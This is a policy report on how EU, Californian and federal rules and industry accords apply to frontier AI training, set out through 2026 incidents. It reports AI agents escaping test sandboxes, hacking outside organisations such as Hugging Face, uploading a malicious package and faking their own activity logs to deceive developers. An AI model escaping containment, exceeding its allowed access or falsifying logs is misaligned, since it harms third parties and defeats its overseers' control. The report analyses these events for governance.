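The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw the process first-hand. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them.

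The Commission sent some of the most advanced developers requests about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The figure of 30 firms in much of the press coverage is therefore a poor measure of how widely the Commission was investigating safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

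The Commission's interest in the escapes became explicit in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found that the companies volunteered too little information. Its questions covered the same subjects as the August safety requests, but it is unclear whether they were part of those requests or came later.

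Google might have to answer similar questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. All three developers had signed the code by then, so signing it was not enough to prevent such accidents.

By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced any breach or fine under the systemic-risk rules. Its newest measure under the Act was a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported.

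Virkkunen has defended the Act as adequate for systems that escape control, and pointed out that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her comments on the companies were more about release. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market. Keeping a system off the market would not have helped Hugging Face.

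### Does the code only repeat what companies already do?

The code is heavily based on the companies' frameworks. Its risk tiers resemble their capability thresholds, and OpenAI could meet the requirement for cybersecurity tiers largely by reusing the wording of its High and Critical levels. Under the code, each company also chooses its own trigger points and decides how much risk is acceptable. If the companies' frameworks were too weak to prevent the accidents of 2026, the code may have the same faults.

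AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the code would nevertheless push developers towards measurably safer practices. The best support for this is the code's requirements for a company that relaxes its framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each dropped their testing intervals by publishing a new version of their framework. A signatory can still do that, but it must record how and why the framework changed and give the regulator an unredacted copy.

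Signatories also promise that their frameworks will be at least "state-of-the-art". If one company shows that it can monitor all its reinforcement learning at a tolerable cost, as OpenAI says it now does, the AI Office could ask the others why they don't. The standard can therefore rise without a change in the law, but only if at least one company goes first and the regulator can judge whether a new practice works.

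### Whether the Commission has the expertise

Even developers find it difficult to judge their own safeguards. To do so, the Commission would need specialists who can tell whether a sandbox will contain a model that finds unknown flaws in software, or whether a model scored low on a test only because it recognised the test. Companies compete for the same specialists. As the new powers took effect, Tech Policy Press reported doubts about whether regulators could keep pace with such systems.

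The Commission can get outside help with this work. It has a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The AI Office has also named a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about a problem in training long before any outside tester could find it. The Act also requires the company to produce the evidence, and finding a gap in a company's account takes less expertise and computing power than repeating its tests.

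ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had uneven access to frontier models so far. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* reports that the agency received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch but waited months for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It got access to Mythos 5 only in September, after a version of the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a test.

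## American state laws, from SB 1047 to SB 53 and after

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the first binding American rules for frontier models came from the states. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers before they began training a model, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

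### What SB 1047 would have required before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered developers that fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the computing thresholds from 2027.

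Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, even by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to implement a written safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, its tests and the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown.

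The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it. Much of the wording in the companies' own frameworks would probably not have met that requirement. For example, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it does not define that standard.

Before using the model for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation", even practical work inside the company, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used or released the model.

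This ban had an exception for evaluation, so it probably would not have applied to the test that led to the July breach. But the developer would still have owed the duties that began before training, including taking reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the attorney general could have read the unredacted audit report and protocol. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

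The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to ask whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the customer's run. This would have had little effect on OpenAI or Google training on computers they control, but it could have revealed a large run by a newcomer.

### The arguments and the veto

Opponents thought the bill addressed dangers that nobody had seen. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leadership also opposed the bill. The objection that the dangers were hypothetical had some basis in 2024, when arguments that models could be dangerous before release relied largely on forecasts and analogies. Supporters thought the state should act before a disaster, because rules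 written afterwards would come too late for the people harmed.

Newsom also wrote in his September 2024 *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or used for critical decisions (quoted by The Decoder). He was open to a law for California alone but wanted it to rest on "empirical evidence and science" (reported by Legal Dive).

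His point about size has some merit. Companies keep finding ways to train stronger models with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous ones. But that is a reason to revise the threshold, as the bill allowed, or to add rules for smaller models, not to exempt the largest ones.

The argument about deployment is weaker when applied to training. OpenAI had not deployed its research model in a high-risk environment, or released it at all, when the agents broke out of their test. In a post on the veto, thezvi argued that the state had to make developers build such systems safely because it could not later enforce limits on how people used them or on what the systems did themselves. The July breach supports his argument, since there were no users to restrict.

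State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local after the breach that the bill would have covered it. He may be right. The bill's safety incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls, and both occurred in July. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that reading a company's private files to pass a test caused far less than $500 million of damage.

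A report to the state would have come after the breach, so only the protocol and the audits could have helped prevent it. An auditor might have noticed in early 2026 that OpenAI ran hacking tests with no person or monitor reading the agents' reasoning, though OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of more obvious warnings. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wanted a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning directly.

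### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but has no cost threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

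A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. However, the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that number, so early in a run the law may already apply to the company but arguably not yet to the model.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

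- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition easily includes accidents in training. If a model attacked a power company during a reinforcement learning run and caused $2 billion of damage, the accident would qualify even though nobody had released the model. But most of the duties apply to later events.

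### What a company must publish, and what it tells the state in private

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model evading human oversight. The developer must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not require the same explanation for a decision to start or continue a training run.

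According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could satisfy the duty on internal use with a demanding review or a fairly loose one. The bill also leaves "internal use" undefined, so a company can argue that a model still in training or testing is not yet in use.

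When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the agency.

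These internal summaries are confidential. Earlier drafts had made the risk assessments for internal models public, but a California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. The state can learn from the summaries about a danger from a model that has not been released to customers, which the voluntary frameworks do not guarantee. But outside researchers cannot check the company's reasoning, and SB 53 neither requires the agency's approval for anything nor gives it the power to stop the use of a model.

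Employees may be a better source of information about training. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

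The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who happens to notice agents passing notes during a training run may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from the special protection before passing the bill.

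### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If the company breaks it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest companies the requirement covers, with revenues just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent.

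The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaking its own Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. If each release were one violation of the highest severity, the penalties would total $3 million.

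OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments did not obviously replace the missing ones. SB 53 makes this kind of accusation possible, because an outsider only has to compare a specific promise with what the company published.

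It also shows why a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Suppose a framework commits a company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If the company skips a test, the attorney general can sue. If the company first deletes the interval, it can skip the next test without committing a violation. It only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the justification doesn't have to convince anyone.

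SB 53 therefore does more to stop developers from quietly breaking their commitments than from openly weakening them. It would have allowed Google DeepMind and Anthropic to remove their testing intervals, as long as they published their reasons. A vague promise to test "where appropriate" carries even less legal risk for a developer, because the attorney general would find a breach very hard to prove.

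A company may also keep its strictest promises outside the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53. OpenAI, for example, leaves its halting rule in its Preparedness Framework. The attorney general could argue that this document counts too, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the law requires a company to follow only the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53.

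Another clause might cover some of these cases. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. A company that publicly claimed to follow a halting rule while ignoring it could be liable, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no physical harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

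Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that a model in a reinforcement learning run has broken out of its sandbox and copied private files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $5 million. California's rules would require the following reports.

| Report | When it would be due | Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | By 16 March (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | The model deceived its developer in the way described above |
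| SB 53 urgent report | By 2 March (24 hours) | Police or another suitable authority | The event is a critical safety incident and also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | With the next regular summary | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The company treats the run as internal use and has assessed its catastrophic risk |
| Incident report under the vetoed SB 1047 | By 4 March (72 hours) | Attorney general | The event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm |

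If the model exploited a flaw and left without deceiving its developer, SB 53 would not require an incident report, because the damage is far below $1 billion and nobody is injured. SB 53 also does not require the developer to tell the company whose files the model copied, though other laws might. The EU's code of practice calls for the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, if the code covers the model.

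The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. If the server belonged to a hospital and the break-in endangered patients, the rule would apply only if the event already counted as a critical safety incident. Before anyone was injured, it would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer.

### The July breach under SB 53

California considered this question at an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the agency added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thought it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

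Snow's conclusion fits the categories that depend on harm, but the deception category is harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research's report on the breach, published 16 days after he testified, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, so it is hard to argue that it was designed to elicit deception of OpenAI's own staff. The dispute would depend on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how to measure that.

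Legislators had meant to cover more than this. An earlier account by the California State Senate gave "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control over a model as examples of reportable incidents. Late in the process, legislators limited some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. If loss of control alone had remained reportable, the July breach would very probably have qualified.

The public would not have learned of the breach much sooner from a report, because the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 or 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI publicly attributed the breach to its models. The reporting duty matters more for incidents that a company would prefer not to announce, and California later alleged that OpenAI had many such incidents.

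Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal controls. The proposal would have extended SB 53 to the stage at which the agents escaped.

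The proposal was fairly narrow, though. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. The escape on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, might not have met either condition. A better rule would also cover successful escapes that do no damage, because they show that the containment does not work.

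### Investigations and California's lawsuit

In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI without waiting for SB 53 to be amended. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI never released it. Members of Congress also demanded key records, with little success. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

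California went furthest, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Both rules apply to businesses of every kind. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and claimed that OpenAI had misled the public about its precautions.

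According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. The higher figure counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. The complaint mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Bonta also complained that OpenAI had not given the state details of dozens of incidents.

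No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI company had identified. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed such incidents, which supports the second point. But the fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence of a particular test, because the company may still have taken too little care.

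The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, another to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The orders could matter much more, because the complaint includes the escape of 20 September and a court could therefore decide how OpenAI must contain and supervise its training runs.

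An advantage of general law is that Bonta does not need to show a catastrophe, a release or a broken promise in a framework. But a company planning a training run cannot look up what a court will later consider adequate, and the case against OpenAI can come only after the damage. SB 1047 would have required the company to write down its safeguards beforehand and given a court something definite to judge it against.

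### What other state bills add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. For the break-in discovered on 1 March in the example above, the deadline would be 4 March if the event met New York's definition of an incident. A faster report gives officials a better chance to warn other possible victims while a model's stolen credentials still work.

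Illinois's SB 315 is notable for requiring annual audits. SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, whose role could presumably be very small. An audit can establish whether the company followed its own procedures during past training runs. It is less useful for stopping a dangerous run, which may start and finish between two audits.

Two Californian bills address the quality of AI auditors and certifiers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify how developers manage risk. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct. Such rules could make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor that depends on its fees. Neither bill was designed to require an auditor's approval before a company trains a model.

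### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where a federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. The Senate had rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that in March 2026 the White House and its allies in Congress hoped to add pre-emption to a package on children's online safety, after failing twice to attach it to unrelated bills.

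President Trump had meanwhile tried to restrain the states through the executive branch. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The task force existed by January, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes other parts of the order, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws, as stalled months later.

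An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may persuade a state to change one. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's could conflict with federal rules and so have no force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

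In March, the White House sent Congress the most important federal proposal for training. It recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would have blocked another bill like SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) notes that states could still have enforced general fraud and consumer protection laws against AI developers. California could perhaps have brought part of its case against OpenAI under that exception, but could not have set rules for the company's next training run.

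A draft bill proposed in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, divided powers in a similar way. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them power over its use. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems.

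The federal draft would have been stricter than SB 53 in some ways. A company that broke one promise for 30 days might face a single $1 million penalty under the Californian law, but up to $30 million under the draft. However, the draft's federal audits and disclosure rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and in the meantime a state could not have responded to an accident like the July breach with a new rule for training. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, raised the same concern about a three-year pre-emption provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia argued "three years is a lifetime in AI".

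Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt less. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier models. Under the bill, California could not have used a new reporting rule to close the gap that the July breach exposed. A rule about monitoring models in training might still have been allowed, since the bill does not obviously cover monitoring.

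After the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

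The technology industry prefers a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry association, argued that conflicting state rules were especially expensive for small companies. His concern is reasonable for consumer products, but the frontier laws mostly exempt small companies through their computation and revenue thresholds. If federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, someone would still have to decide which state laws were stricter. That can be hard to judge if, for example, a state audits developers only once a year but includes their training runs, while federal law requires audits every six months but covers only released models.

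## The White House accord and the planned industry standards body

No American law yet requires a company to hold back a training run, so a company that holds one back bears the burden alone. In the autumn of 2026 the leading developers tried several ways to share that burden. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for slowing development together, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on setting up an industry standards body.

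### Why it is expensive to hold back alone

A company that pauses training mainly loses time. Suppose two companies progress at the same rate and the first is three months ahead. If the first pauses for six weeks to repair its containment, it loses about half its lead, but it keeps the whole lead if both pause. The loss may be larger if models help to build their successors, because a pause then also delays the tools for the next round of research.

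Whether an agreement can solve this problem depends on what the companies want. Suppose each values racing against the other at 1 point and holding back alone at 0. If holding back together is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2, each company will hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. They need a way to check on each other, but they don't need penalties. If racing alone is worth 4, each company gains 1 point by racing, whatever the other does, and the agreement will fail unless a company loses more than 1 point by breaching it.

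OpenAI said in an essay published on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI gave its September pause as an example of a decision that set it back against competitors. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

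But OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponed pretraining run also show that a company can accept a short delay without any promise from its rivals. The drawbacks of delaying are a much stronger argument against an open-ended halt, such as the one Anthropic's withdrawn pledge could have required.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes the steps:

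1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops.
2. The companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from the governments of democratic countries.
3. Those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Evaluators inside several companies could also make the second step easier, since each company would have some evidence that the others were keeping their promises.

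He divided the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty. Governments could start by banning obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, or, hardest of all, slow AI development as a whole. He thought that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. The comparison is helpful on strategy but less so on verification, because inspectors could count missiles, but it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether its computers are training a new model or running an old one.

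Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to the first step and said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he thought the companies' older frameworks focused too much on deploying finished models. He wrote that OpenAI now prepared safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model substantially more capable. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he went further at the United Nations later that month, saying that developers should not train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

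### Which evaluators have started, and what they can see

Anthropic moved first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

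This access includes information about training. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to know how it trained its models and how its safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Anthropic's staff can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic still withholds the details of model architecture, which could make it harder for METR to judge a new design that changes how well monitors can read a model's reasoning.

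METR is also one of the four assessors that OpenAI engaged in November. The others are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally; and Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, including information about training | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
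| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material on biological and chemical weapons for one chapter of a Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; OpenAI and METR are still negotiating a broader study of monitoring |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
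| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, partly to monitor training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this work is directly about training. For example, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies.

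But the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the announcement a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they still had to. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, however, thought the projects were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

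The lack of access to staff and their messages matters because poor communication between OpenAI's teams contributed to the July breach. An evaluator might have discovered this by talking to the teams but could not have done so from checkpoints alone.

Another difficulty is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator include economic independence,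 and it is doubtful that Accenture meets this condition.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can look at Anthropic's training and criticise it, but the announced terms don't give it the power to stop a training run.

### What the accord requires

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

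- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models,
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too, and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It also commits companies to ensuring their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is stronger than the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which companies assess risks during training only "as appropriate". The promise about hacking also fits the accidents of 2026 better than a mass-casualty threshold does.

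But the accord has no rule about when to start, slow or stop a run. A company could monitor a model closely, see that it was becoming dangerous and continue to train it without clearly breaking any of the four promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is also no common auditor or test method. One company's audit could therefore be far more demanding than another's. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might narrow the difference.

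Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this. A public promise might already have some legal effect under rules against misleading statements, such as the one in California's SB 53.

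Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the most visible steps. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. This is plausible, because the accord requires only an independent assessment of the company's controls, not an evaluator with an employee's access. It is less clear how Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have carried out their promises.

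The signatories did not immediately release fewer models. In early November, the Tribune cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down. Later that month, Anthropic paused such releases and postponed its pretraining run. This is better evidence of restraint, but Anthropic described those decisions as its own.

### The planned Standards Authority

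The idea of an industry body is older than the accord. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before the public could use them. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay. On 24 September its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

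The planners tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before deployment, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. The planners disagreed about whether it should also test models itself. Some thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

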